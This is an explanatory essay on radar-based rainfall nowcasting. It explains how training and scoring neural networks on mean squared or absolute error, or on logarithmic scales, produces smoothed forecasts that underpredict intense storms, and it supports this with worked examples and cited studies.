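# Why smoothed-out rainfall forecasts minimise average error and miss storms

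## Rainfall forecasts from radar and how their error is averaged

Precipitation nowcasting means forecasting rain, snow and hail minutes to hours ahead, in enough detail to distinguish one town from the next. Keith Browning first defined the term in 1981. The World Meteorological Organization now applies it to any method that forecasts with local detail up to six hours ahead, according to *Nowcasting Guidelines* (Schmid, Wang and Harou, 2019). Rain nowcasts usually start from weather radar. A computer takes the last few radar maps and predicts the next ones.

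Over the past decade, neural networks have become the leading way to forecast rain from radar. Their developers have often trained and judged them by average error, which is the gap between forecast and observed rain at each point of the map, averaged over all the points. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *MW-Nowcast* that early networks captured changes in the rain better than older methods did. However, their forecasts often turned smooth at longer lead times (further ahead of the last observation), weakening the most intense cores, which are the part of the rain that floods streets.

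### Radar maps and their units

A weather radar sends short pulses of microwaves and records their echo from raindrops. The delay of the echo gives the distance of the rain, and its strength indicates how much rain there is. Schmid and colleagues rank radar as the most important instrument for nowcasting because it observes the falling particles directly, covers a large area, and updates every few minutes. Weather services merge readings from many radars into one composite map on a regular grid. The British composite that Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues used in *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021) has 1,536 by 1,280 cells, each 1 km across, and is updated every five minutes. Cells stay blank where no radar reaches or a radar is out of order, and they are excluded from both training and evaluation.

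The echo strength, or reflectivity $Z$, grows so steeply with the size of the drops that meteorologists put it on a logarithmic scale, in units of dBZ. To get from there to a rain rate $R$ in millimetres per hour they assume a power law, $Z = aR^b$, which on the logarithmic scale becomes

$$\text{dBZ} = 10\log_{10} a + 10\,b\log_{10} R .$$

*Deep Learning and the Weather Forecasting Problem*, by Gao, Shi and colleagues, uses $a = 58.53$ and $b = 1.56$ for Hong Kong. With these constants, 20 dBZ corresponds to 1.4 mm/h, 30 dBZ to 6.2 mm/h, 40 dBZ to 27 mm/h and 50 dBZ to 118 mm/h. Each additional 10 dBZ multiplies the rain rate by about 4.4.

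The constants are empirical and vary with the kind of precipitation. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of Hong Kong radar, used $a = 118.239$ and $b = 1.5241$, which convert an echo of 40 dBZ to 18 mm/h instead of 27. The "observed" rain in a radar map is therefore an estimate, and a rough one for heavy rain.

The choice of unit also affects any average. The midpoint of 20 and 40 dBZ is 30 dBZ, or about 6 mm/h, but the midpoint of the two corresponding rain rates is 14 mm/h. Average error in dBZ is therefore a different measure from average error in mm/h, and a model that does well on one will not necessarily do well on the other.

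### From past maps to future maps

A nowcasting model takes a short run of recent maps and predicts a run of future maps on the same grid. Ravuri and colleagues tested a network that generates many possible outcomes. They gave it four maps covering the previous 20 minutes, and it produced 18 maps reaching 90 minutes ahead. On a square of 256 by 256 cells, a single forecast contains almost 1.2 million rain rates. The Microsoft system of Wang and colleagues takes nine maps at ten-minute intervals and returns 36, covering the next six hours.

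The simplest method uses the latest radar map as the forecast for every lead time. Meteorologists call this Eulerian persistence. It is hard to beat for the first few minutes, and it is the baseline that any other method has to improve on.

Lagrangian persistence forecasts rain by moving the latest radar map. *Optical flow models as an open benchmark for radar-based precipitation nowcasting* (Ayzel, Heistermann and Winterrath, 2019) splits the method into tracking and extrapolation. In the tracking step, an algorithm compares successive maps to estimate the velocity of the rain, often with optical flow, a group of techniques for inferring motion from a series of images. In the extrapolation step, it displaces the latest map along those velocities. The method assumes that the rain keeps its intensity as it travels, so a core of 40 mm/h stays at 40 mm/h in its new position, apart from a little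 smoothing when the algorithm fits the displaced values back onto the grid. Its obvious weakness is that storms in the forecast cannot form, grow or die.

Numerical weather models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere, can in principle do all three. But they run too slowly to update every few minutes, and Ravuri and colleagues note that a simulation takes more than two hours to settle after it starts.

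Neural networks learn to predict future radar maps from past ones by training on a large archive of radar sequences. Shi and colleagues introduced the first well-known design, the convolutional long short-term memory network, or ConvLSTM. It keeps a memory at every location of the grid. At each time step, it uses the new map and the previous states of neighbouring locations to compute how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Because each update uses neighbouring locations, the network can represent rain moving across the grid. One stack of these layers compresses the past maps into a set of states, and a second stack starts from those states and produces the future maps one step at a time.

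The U-Net, the other common design, takes the past maps together as layers of one image instead of keeping a running memory. It shrinks that image in stages to extract the broad pattern, then enlarges it to full size. Direct links between the shrinking and enlarging halves carry fine detail across. *RainNet v1.0* (Ayzel, Scheffer and Heistermann, 2020) presents RainNet, a U-Net with about 31 million adjustable parameters, trained on German radar maps with the same 1 km and five-minute spacing as the British ones. RainNet uses four maps to predict a single map five minutes ahead. For longer lead times, its developers feed the output back in as if it were an observation, and twelve rounds give a one-hour forecast.

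In their standard form, both designs output one number for each cell and lead time to represent the full range of possible outcomes.

### Training loss and evaluation score

A network is trained by adjusting its parameters slightly after each batch of examples to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The finished forecast is then judged by a score, which often uses a different formula. Shi and colleagues trained their network on cross-entropy, a loss borrowed from classification, computed on grey-level pixel values, but judged it by squared error in rain rate, among other scores. RainNet's loss was the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine of the error, which behaves like half the squared error when the error is small and like the absolute error when it is large. Ayzel and colleagues computed this loss on the logarithm of the rain depth, but their scores compared rain rates. When a forecast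 underestimates heavy rain, one therefore has to ask whether the loss or the score is responsible.

The two classic measures of average error can serve in either role. Write $f$ for the forecast rain rate and $o$ for the observed one, and let the index $c$ run over $C$ cells, $t$ over $T$ lead times and $n$ over $N$ cases, a case being one occasion on which the model issued a forecast. The mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) are

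$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NTC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(f_{ntc}-o_{ntc}\right)^2$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NTC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|f_{ntc}-o_{ntc}\right|$$

Some researchers sum over the cells instead of averaging, which changes the size of the result but not the ranking of models on the same grid. One error of 10 mm/h counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 mm/h under MSE, and as much as ten under MAE. Both formulas weight every cell equally, whether it covers a city or moorland, and whether it is dry or under heavy rain.

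Other scores first turn the rain rate into a yes-or-no event by means of a threshold. Each cell then falls into one of four classes. *Forecast verification*, an online guide written by meteorologists, illustrates them with an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain observed | No rain observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain forecast** | 82 hits | 38 false alarms |
| **No rain forecast** | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives |

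Three ratios follow from the table. The probability of detection (POD) is the share of observed events that the forecast caught, the false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of forecast events that did not happen, and the critical success index (CSI) sets the hits against everything that was either forecast or observed:

$$\text{POD} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}} = \frac{82}{105} = 0.78$$

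$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}} = \frac{38}{120} = 0.32$$

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}} = \frac{82}{143} = 0.57$$

A perfect forecast has a POD and a CSI of 1 and a FAR of 0. All three scores deliberately leave out correct negatives, because in a dry climate anyone can get many of them by forecasting no rain. The share of correct forecasts, 83% in this example, includes them. According to the guide, this share can mislead when the event is rare.

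A CSI is hard to interpret without its threshold. Shi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 mm/h, which separates rain from no rain, so a network can score very well on their CSI without ever forecasting a downpour.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes. It measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the observed value, and lower is better.

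### How little of the map is heavy rain

Most of a radar map is dry most of the time. In British data for 2016 to 2019, Ravuri and colleagues found no rain in about 89% of grid cells and more than 4 mm/h in fewer than 0.4%. The Hong Kong data of Gao and colleagues come from a much wetter climate and cover only days classed as rainy from gauge readings. Even there, 90.25% of the values are below 0.5 mm/h, which they label hardly noticeable, and 0.42% reach 30 mm/h, the level they associate with a rainstorm warning.

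On the British figures, missing heavy rain adds little to the average error. A forecast that is 4 mm/h too low in every cell where more than 4 mm/h fell, and perfect everywhere else, misses a large part of the country's heavy rain. Its MAE is still below 0.016 mm/h, about half the 1/32 mm/h step to which the British maps are rounded. MSE penalises large errors more, but not enough to expose the failure, because the forecast scores no worse than one that is a quarter of a millimetre per hour off in every cell. A forecast that never exceeded 4 mm/h would be on the correct side of that threshold in more than 99.6% of cells, but its POD and CSI would be zero.

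That last 0.4% matters a great deal to the people who use nowcasts. Ravuri and colleagues list emergency services, flood warning, energy management, air traffic control, shipping and retail among the users, and say that heavier rain, though rarer, affects lives and the economy more. Gao and colleagues, several of whom work at the Hong Kong Observatory, say the most important use is to support the rainstorm warnings on which government departments and infrastructure managers act. Ayzel and colleagues name flash floods, landslides and overflowing sewers as the impacts that call for early warning.

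All of these depend on intense rain over a particular place. In late July 2025, extreme rainfall over the Miyun district of Beijing and neighbouring Hebei killed 30 people and forced 80,332 to relocate, according to Wang and colleagues. With a few hours' notice of such rain, authorities can issue warnings, manage drainage and move emergency crews into position, which they don't need to do for drizzle.

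The forecast with the lowest average error may not be the best one to trust in a storm. Ayzel and colleagues tested RainNet on eleven summer rain events in Germany against Eulerian persistence and an optical flow model that moves the latest radar map. RainNet had the lowest MAE at every lead time up to an hour, and the best CSI at thresholds of 0.125, 1 and 5 mm/h. At 10 and 15 mm/h the optical flow model had the better CSI, which Ayzel and colleagues attribute to the smoothness of RainNet's maps.

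Shi and colleagues had already seen something similar in Hong Kong, where optical flow forecasts looked sharper than their network's but raised more false alarms. They suspected that the blur came from the uncertainty of the task itself, and that a forecaster who cannot know where the rain will go can only keep the error down by blurring the map. If they were right, the network smoothed its forecasts because smoothing lowers the average error. The mean of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error, and the median has the lowest expected absolute error. A forecast can therefore have the lowest average error and still show almost no heavy rain.

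## Why the lowest-error forecast at one place is a mean or a median

For a single grid cell and lead time, the latest radar maps narrow down how much rain may fall but leave several outcomes possible. The probabilities of these outcomes, given what the forecaster knows at the time, form the conditional distribution. Suppose an intense storm is heading roughly towards the cell but may pass to one side, and that on such occasions 40 mm/h falls three times in ten and the cell stays dry the other seven.

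A forecaster who has to give one number can work out the expected error of each candidate, which is the error under each outcome weighted by that outcome's probability:

| Forecast (mm/h) | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 × 40² = 480 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 |
| 12 | 0.3 × 28² + 0.7 × 12² = 336 | 0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 12 = 16.8 |
| 40 | 0.7 × 40² = 1120 | 0.7 × 40 = 28 |

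Forecasting the mean, 12 mm/h, gives the lowest average squared error, even though that rate never occurs. The lowest average absolute error comes from forecasting the median, which is zero. Forecasting the storm's actual rate gives the highest average error of the three on both measures.

### The mean has the lowest expected squared error

Write $Y$ for the rain rate that will fall, $f$ for the forecast and $\mu = E[Y]$ for the conditional mean, where $E$ stands for the probability-weighted average. The error splits into two parts:

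$$f - Y = (f-\mu) + (\mu - Y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the outcomes gives

$$E[(f-Y)^2] = (f-\mu)^2 + 2(f-\mu)\,E[\mu - Y] + E[(\mu-Y)^2]$$

The middle term is zero, because an outcome's departures from its own mean average out. The last term is the conditional variance, so

$$E[(f-Y)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (f-\mu)^2$$

In the storm example the mean is 0.3 × 40 = 12 and the variance is 336. Forecasting zero raises the expected squared error above the variance by 12² = 144, and forecasting 40 raises it by 28² = 784. The forecaster controls only this added error. The 336 comes from uncertainty about where the storm is going, and it would shrink only if the radar maps or other data gave more information about the storm's path.

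This result holds for any distribution with a finite variance, whatever its shape. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, objects that squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors, whereas rainfall has a large probability at exactly zero and a long upper tail. Minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian of constant spread, and a model trained with another loss may well learn the mean of a rain distribution more efficiently from a limited archive. But the mean still minimises expected squared error when the distribution is far from Gaussian, as in the cell with two possible outcomes, where the best forecast is 12.

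Forecasting the mean gives the correct total rainfall. If the storm situation arises a hundred times and lasts an hour each time, forecasts of 12 mm/h add up to 1,200 mm, and so do thirty downpours of 40 mm. This suits a hydrologist who needs the average amount of water, but a forecast of 12 mm/h never triggers a warning set at 30 mm/h.

The error keeps rising as the forecast moves towards the storm value, from 336 at 12 mm/h to 400 at 20, 660 at 30 and 1120 at 40. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, call this property order-sensitivity. It means that a forecast between the optimum and another forecast has an expected score at least as good as the more distant one. For single numbers, this holds under weak conditions for any score whose unique optimum is the requested quantity. A network that minimises squared error therefore can't lower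 that error by moving its forecast part of the way from 12 mm/h towards a realistic downpour.

### The median has the lowest expected absolute error

For absolute error, consider what happens when the forecaster raises $f$ by a small amount $\delta$. The error grows by $\delta$ for every outcome at or below the forecast and shrinks by $\delta$ for every outcome above it. The expected error changes by

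$$\delta\,[P(Y \le f) - P(Y > f)]$$

Raising the forecast reduces the average absolute error as long as more than half the probability lies above it. Once more than half lies at or below it, raising it further increases the error. The error is therefore smallest at the median, where the two sides balance.

In the storm example, there is a 70% chance of no rain. Each extra 1 mm/h in the forecast adds 0.7 mm/h to the expected absolute error and subtracts 0.3 mm/h. For a forecast $f$ between 0 and 40 mm/h, the expected absolute error is therefore $12 + 0.4f$, which is lowest at $f = 0$.

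Under MAE, a dry forecast is best wherever the chance of rain is below one half, however much rain might fall. In the storm example, the best forecast would still be zero if the possible rainfall were 100 mm/h instead of 40. Likewise, the median reaches a threshold such as 10 or 30 mm/h only if the chance of at least that much rain is one half or more. The mean can exceed a threshold at a lower chance, and in the storm example it exceeds 10 mm/h on a 30% chance. Over the hundred storm situations, the median forecasts add up to zero, while 1,200 mm of rain falls.

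If the chance of the downpour is exactly one half, every forecast from 0 to 40 mm/h is a median and has the same expected absolute error of 20 mm/h. With only two possible outcomes, the forecast that minimises absolute error is 0 when the chance is below one half and the full 40 mm/h when it is above, whereas the forecast that minimises squared error lies in between.

### Why the forecasts vary less than the rain

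So far the radar maps have been fixed. Over many occasions they change, and the best forecast changes with them. Let $X$ stand for the maps and $m(X)$ for the mean rain rate given those maps. The law of total variance divides the variability of the rain into a part the maps cannot predict and a part they can:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)] + \operatorname{Var}(m(X))$$

To prove this, we split $Y - E[Y]$ as before, into $(Y - m(X)) + (m(X) - E[Y])$, then square and average. The cross term vanishes because, for any given set of maps, the departures $Y - m(X)$ average to zero. The average of $(Y - m(X))^2$ cannot be negative, so the conditional means never vary more than the rain does, and they vary less unless the maps determine the rain exactly.

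Suppose a storm approaches the cell on half of all occasions, giving the 30% chance of 40 mm/h. On the other half, the radar shows nothing nearby and the cell is certain to stay dry. Rain of 40 mm/h then falls on 15% of occasions, so the variance of the rain is 0.15 × 0.85 × 40² = 204. The unpredictable part of that variance is 336 when a storm approaches and 0 when none does, which averages 168. The best forecast under squared error is 12 mm/h when a storm approaches and 0 otherwise, so the forecasts have a variance of 36, which is the rest of the 204. The standard deviation is 6 mm/h for the forecasts and about 14 mm/h for the rain.

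With less information, the forecasts flatten further. If the radar could not tell approaching storms from clear conditions, the best forecast would be 6 mm/h every time. Forecasts trained on squared error tend towards this constant forecast as the lead time grows and the latest maps become less useful for predicting the rain.

A forecaster could restore the missing variability by forecasting 40 mm/h on a random three in ten of the storm occasions and zero on the rest. The forecasts would then vary as much as the rain, but their expected squared error would be 672, twice that of forecasting 12 mm/h each time.

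A median forecast, however, can vary more than the rain itself. If approaching storms brought a 60% chance of 40 mm/h instead of 30%, the median forecast would alternate between 40 and 0, with a variance of 400. The rain, falling on 30% of occasions overall, would have a variance of only 336. In practice, nowcasts rarely give any one cell as much as a 50% chance of very heavy rain far ahead, so minimising MAE usually removes downpours from the forecast.

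### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call the shrinkage of conditional means regression to the mean. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children from 205 couples with their parents' heights. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, and averaged each couple into a single "mid-parent". On average, the children of unusually tall or short couples were only two-thirds as far from the population's typical height of 68¼ inches as their mid-parents were.

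Galton explained this by inheritance. He argued that children also inherit from remoter ancestors, who on average resemble the whole population, and that this dilutes what they receive from their parents. But his own table also showed the effect in reverse. The most likely mid-parent height for an exceptionally tall man was only one-third as far from the average as his own height, and children cannot dilute their parents' height. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, therefore treats the effect as statistical, not genetic. He simulates the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people, measured twice, with a correlation of just under 0.8 between the readings. The population as a whole does not change, but the 285 people with high first readings average more than 2 mmHg lower on the second, because their first readings were high partly by chance and the chance part does not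 repeat.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* illustrates this with parents and children whose heights both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, and a correlation of 0.5. The line that best predicts a child's height has a slope of 0.5 × 2.8/2 = 0.7. Parents of 70.2 inches are one standard deviation above average, and their child's predicted height is 69.6 inches, half a standard deviation above average. The predictions have a standard deviation of 1.4 inches, half that of the children's actual heights. Their variance is therefore a quarter of the actual variance, and that fraction is the square of the correlation.

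The storm forecast behaves in the same way. When it predicts 12 mm/h, the rain that follows averages 12 mm/h, so the forecast is not too low on average and has no bias. But it also predicts 12 mm/h every time 40 mm/h falls, so it underestimates every downpour.

Nowcasting researchers use "regression to the mean" to describe the flattening of peaks. *MZ-Rain* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting rain at individual weather stations, attributes competing models' underestimation of one heavy rain event to "regression-to-the-mean effects". Strictly, the term describes how the best forecast under squared error behaves when information is incomplete, and it implies no fault in the model. A model that predicts higher peaks must then either extract more information from its inputs or have a larger expected squared error. If its squared error is also lower, the competitors had not reached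 the lowest error available to them, and part of their underestimation was avoidable.

### Matching the score to the requested forecast

A forecaster therefore needs to know which quantity to state. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, builds a general theory on this. In his terms, a score $S(f, y)$ is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean or the median, if stating that quantity gives the lowest expected score under every distribution in the class considered. For a quantity $t$ and any other forecast $f$,

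$$E[S(t, Y)] \le E[S(f, Y)]$$

An error measure is strictly consistent for a statistic, such as the mean, if forecasting that statistic gives a lower expected error than any other forecast. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median, under mild conditions such as finite variance in the case of the mean.

Other scores share these targets. Under some smoothness conditions, the scores consistent for the mean are exactly the Bregman functions:

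$$S(f,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(y-f)$$

Here $\phi$ is any convex (upward-curving) function and $\phi'$ is its slope. The score is the height of the curve at the observation above the straight line that touches the curve at the forecast. Choosing $\phi(y) = y^2$ gives squared error. The mean $\mu$ always gives the lowest average score. Averaged over the outcomes, the score for a forecast $f$ exceeds the score for $\mu$ by $\phi(\mu) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(\mu - f)$. This is the height of the curve at the mean above the line that touches it at $f$, which is never negative and is zero when $f = \mu$.

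Replacing squared error with another Bregman function, such as the Tweedie deviance that Hunt proposes as a loss for rain, can change how a network learns and which errors it reduces first, but the best forecast for the storm cell is still 12.

For quantiles, the consistent scores are piecewise linear, possibly after an increasing transformation of the rain rate. The standard score for the quantile at level $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ times the size of the error when the forecast is too low and $1-\alpha$ times the size of the error when it is too high. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two weights are equal and the score is half the absolute error. In the storm example, every quantile below the 70% level is zero and every quantile above it is 40 mm/h. A forecaster asked for the 90% quantile would therefore forecast 40 mm/h, using the same information that gives a mean of 12 mm/h and a median of 0.

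To show what goes wrong when the score does not match the forecast, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of an asset value that, like rain, is never negative, usually small and occasionally large. The value is the square of a Gaussian variable whose variance changes from day to day and averages 1. A "statistician" knows each day's variance and forecasts the conditional mean. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

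| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist, who always forecasts a twentieth of the average value, has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician. Gneiting's "Mr. Bayes" knows only what the statistician knows, except that he is also told in advance which score will be used. He therefore forecasts the median, 0.455 times the day's variance, and lowers the absolute error to 0.86. For the storm cell, too, a forecaster who always says "dry" has a lower expected absolute error (12) than one who correctly states the mean (16.8).

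Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the score beforehand, or asking them for a specific statistic, such as the mean or median, and using a score consistent with it. Meteorologists have often done neither. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, reports that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for single values of quantities such as daily maximum temperature without a policy on which value to give. A team there adopted Huber loss, which squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. The forecast that minimises its expected value is a compromise between the median and the mean. If the loss stops squaring errors once they exceed 3 mm/h, the best forecast for the storm cell would be 1.3 mm/h.

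The theory covers training as well as evaluation. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, explain that if the training loss is strictly consistent for the target quantity, a model able to represent that quantity will converge on it given enough data. A real network has limited data and may not converge on it.

van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, provide a test on rain. They trained the same small U-Net on Dutch radar maps, once with MSE and once with MAE, using only cases in which at least half the final map was wet. Each version did better on its own loss. The MSE-trained network had a test MSE of 0.0151 against 0.0161, and the MAE-trained one had an MAE of 0.0348 against 0.0424.

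The results for light rain also fit the theory. At a threshold of 0.5 mm/h, the MAE-trained network detected 78% of the rainy cells with a false alarm ratio of 22%, while the MSE-trained network detected 84% with a ratio of 33%. We would expect this if the MAE-trained network forecasts rain only where rain is more likely than not.

The theory fits heavy rain less well. The mean of a distribution with a long upper tail is normally above its median, so the MSE-trained network should forecast 10 mm/h more often than the MAE-trained one. But it detected only 7% of cells with that much rain, while the MAE-trained network detected 11%. At 20 mm/h the order reversed, with 5% for the MSE-trained network and 4% for the MAE-trained one. The most likely reason is that neither network had fully learned its target. A third version, trained on several quantiles at once, had a lower MSE than the MSE-trained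 network. If the MSE-trained network had learned the exact conditional mean, this could have happened only through sampling noise. Imperfect training may therefore explain some of the missing heavy rain.

### Training on dBZ or the logarithm of rain

The unit in which a network learns can lower its forecasts further. Dividing all rain rates by a constant makes no difference, because the mean shrinks in the same proportion and converts back exactly. A logarithm is different. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that if a modeller applies a one-to-one function $g$ to both forecast and observation before computing squared error, the best forecast is

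$$g^{-1}\big(E[g(Y)]\big)$$

The forecaster averages the transformed outcomes and converts the result back. For the logarithm this gives $\exp(E[\log Y])$, the geometric mean, which is lower than the arithmetic mean whenever the outcome is uncertain. Averaging in dBZ, also a logarithmic scale, lowers the result in the same way.

Dry cells complicate matters, because zero has no logarithm. Developers can add a small constant $b$ to the rain rate, in which case the best forecast becomes $\exp(E[\log(Y+b)]) - b$. For the storm cell, the choice of scale has a large effect:

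| Scale on which squared error is computed | Best forecast (mm/h) |
|---|---|
| Square of the rain rate | 21.9 |
| Rain rate | 12 |
| Square root of the rain rate | 3.6 |
| Logarithm of the rain rate plus 1 mm/h | 2.0 |
| Logarithm of the rain rate plus 0.1 mm/h | 0.5 |

The result is similar on the dBZ scale. With the Hong Kong constants of Gao and colleagues, 40 mm/h corresponds to 42.7 dBZ. If the developer stores dry cells as 0 dBZ, the average is 12.8 dBZ, which converts back to 0.5 mm/h. When there is a 30% chance of a downpour, the forecast therefore shows rain that Gao and colleagues would class as hardly noticeable.

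The effect remains when rain is certain but its amount is not. Tyralis and Papacharalampous work through the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount is Gaussian. Its arithmetic mean is $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$ times its geometric mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. They use $\sigma = 1.2$ in a simulation, which makes the factor 2.05, so training on the logarithm would roughly halve the forecast.

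Under mean absolute error (MAE), changing the scale doesn't change which outcome is the best forecast. An increasing transformation keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the middle outcome stays in the middle. For the storm cell, the best forecast is no rain, whether it is expressed in mm/h, in dBZ or on any logarithmic scale that can represent a dry cell.

The German network RainNet combines both influences, because its loss resembles a smooth Huber loss and applies to the logarithm of rain depth. For a cell like the one in the example, each choice pulls the best forecast below the arithmetic mean. Uncertainty about the storm therefore explains only part of RainNet's weakness in heavy rain. With the information available, minimising the expected squared error in rain rate requires lowering the forecast from 40 to 12 mm/h. The further drop from 12 to 0.5 mm/h comes from the choice of scale,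 and the developer can avoid it by computing the squared error in mm/h.

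## How uncertainty about where rain will fall blurs the map

Since the mean minimises squared error in each grid cell, the map with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the possible maps. If a storm could end up in several places, the average shows a little of it in each. A network that has learned this average predicts a wide patch of moderate rain where the radar later shows a small, intense core.

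### A known storm in an uncertain place

Take a round storm whose rain rate falls away from its centre along a Gaussian curve. At a distance $x$ from the centre the rate is

$$R(x) = P\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}$$

with a peak $P$ of 60 mm/h and a width $s$ of 3 km, which makes the core about 7 km across at half the peak. Suppose the forecaster knows the storm's shape and strength exactly but its future position only roughly, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation $d$ both east–west and north–south.

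Averaging over the possible positions smears every point of the storm into a Gaussian patch of width $d$. Two Gaussians combined in this way give another Gaussian, whose squared width is $s^2+d^2$. Smearing moves rain around without adding or removing any, so the peak has to fall by the same factor as the area grows:

$$\text{peak} = 60\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+d^2}$$

If the forecaster's main doubt is about the storm's velocity, the position error grows with lead time. An error of 6 km/h in each direction gives the following forecasts:

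| Lead time | Position error (km) | Peak (mm/h) | Area above 1 mm/h (km²) | Area above 10 mm/h (km²) | Area above 30 mm/h (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 232 | 101 | 39 |
| 30 min | 3 | 30 | 385 | 124 | 0 |
| 1 h | 6 | 12 | 703 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 h | 12 | 3.5 | 1,212 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same total rainfall, about 3.4 million cubic metres of water per hour. After half an hour, the forecast barely reaches 30 mm/h at a single point, although the forecaster is certain that 39 km² will get more than 30 mm/h. The forecast area above 10 mm/h grows at first, then shrinks to nothing. So a blurred forecast can show too much moderate rain and too little heavy rain at the same time.

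Once the position error exceeds the storm's width, the median lowers this storm's peak more than the mean does. For a position error $d$ and storm width $s$, the median rain rate at the most likely position of the centre is $60 \times 2^{-(d/s)^2}$. This gives 30 mm/h for an error of 3 km, the same as the mean, but 3.75 mm/h for 6 km and almost zero for 12 km. Unlike the mean map, the median map does not preserve the total rain.

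The forecaster could instead draw the full 60 mm/h storm at its most likely position. We can compare the two maps by their expected squared error, summed over all grid cells and scaled so that an empty map has an error of 1. With a position error of 3 km, the sharp storm has an error of 0.67 and the mean map 0.50. With 6 km, the sharp storm has an error of 1.33 and the mean map 0.80. The sharp storm is then worse than forecasting no rain at all, because a misplaced storm adds error both where it was forecast and where it fell.

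### Growth, decay and new storms

Real storms also strengthen or weaken as they move. If the storm in the example has an even chance of dying out within the hour, the peak of the best forecast halves again, from 12 mm/h to 6. A chance that the storm strengthens raises the mean, but the forecast still shows a single intermediate intensity instead of the weak and strong ones that are possible.

New storms put rain where the latest radar map shows none. Suppose the forecaster expects one new storm of the same size in every 100 by 100 km square, with no idea where. The mean map then gains 0.34 mm/h everywhere, a region-wide drizzle, while the actual storm would bring more than 1 mm/h to about 2% of the square. A forecast that minimises absolute error leaves the new storm out altogether, because no single place is likely to be hit.

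Seed and Bowler (2003), in *A Model to Generate Stochastic Nowcasts of Rainfall*, identified the decay of existing rain and the development of new rain as the limits on forecasts that only move the latest radar map. They proposed forecasting a probability distribution instead of an expected value. The STEPS ensembles take the same approach.

Forecasts that don't smooth the peaks soon have this problem. In *Quantifying and Predicting the Accuracy of Radar-Based Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts*, Fabry and Seed moved radar rain forward without smoothing it, over the central United States for two rainy weeks in August 2006, and compared forecast and observed hourly totals over square basins. Among forecasts of 2 to 5 mm over basins of 10 by 10 km, 2.8% were followed by almost no rain (less than 3% of the forecast amount) in the first hour, 17.8% in the second, 35.9% in the third and 65.4%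 in the sixth. Only 3% of these forecasts were too low in the sixth hour.

The lopsidedness is another case of regression to the mean. Fabry and Seed explain that when a forecast of fairly heavy rain is wrong, the actual rain is more likely to be the common, weak kind than the rarer, even heavier kind. Undamped forecasts of heavy rain are therefore too high on average.

### The same blur, scale by scale

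When the position error is 6 km, scaling the whole storm by a single factor, without widening it, reduces the error most if the factor is one third. The error then falls to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the mean map. The mean map does better because it removes fine detail more than broad structure.

Any rain map can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths, as a sound can be written as a sum of tones. Averaging over a Gaussian position error $d$ multiplies the amplitude of a wave of length $\lambda$ by

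$$e^{-2\pi^2 d^2/\lambda^2}$$

With a position error of 6 km, a wave 100 km long keeps 93% of its amplitude, a 50 km wave keeps 75%, a 20 km wave keeps only 17%, and a 10 km wave keeps less than 0.1%. Moving a broad rain band by 6 km hardly matters, but the same shift puts a peak of the 10 km wave almost where a trough should be.

The multiplier is also the correlation between the wave and its displaced copy. This is a case of a more general rule, which covers growth and decay as well as movement. Let $F$ be one component of the forecast, say all its variation at wavelengths near 20 km, and $O$ the same component of the observed map. Give both a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and let $r$ be their correlation. If the forecaster multiplies the component by $a$, the expected squared error is

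$$E[(aF-O)^2] = a^2 - 2ar + 1 = (a-r)^2 + (1-r^2)$$

The best amplitude is $a = r$, which leaves an error of $1-r^2$ as a fraction of the observed variance. Keeping the full amplitude gives an error of $2(1-r)$. At a correlation of 0.9 the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.20. At 0.3 the error is 0.91 with damping and 1.40 without. Leaving the component out gives an error of 1, so when the correlation is below 0.5, omitting it gives a smaller error than keeping it at full amplitude.

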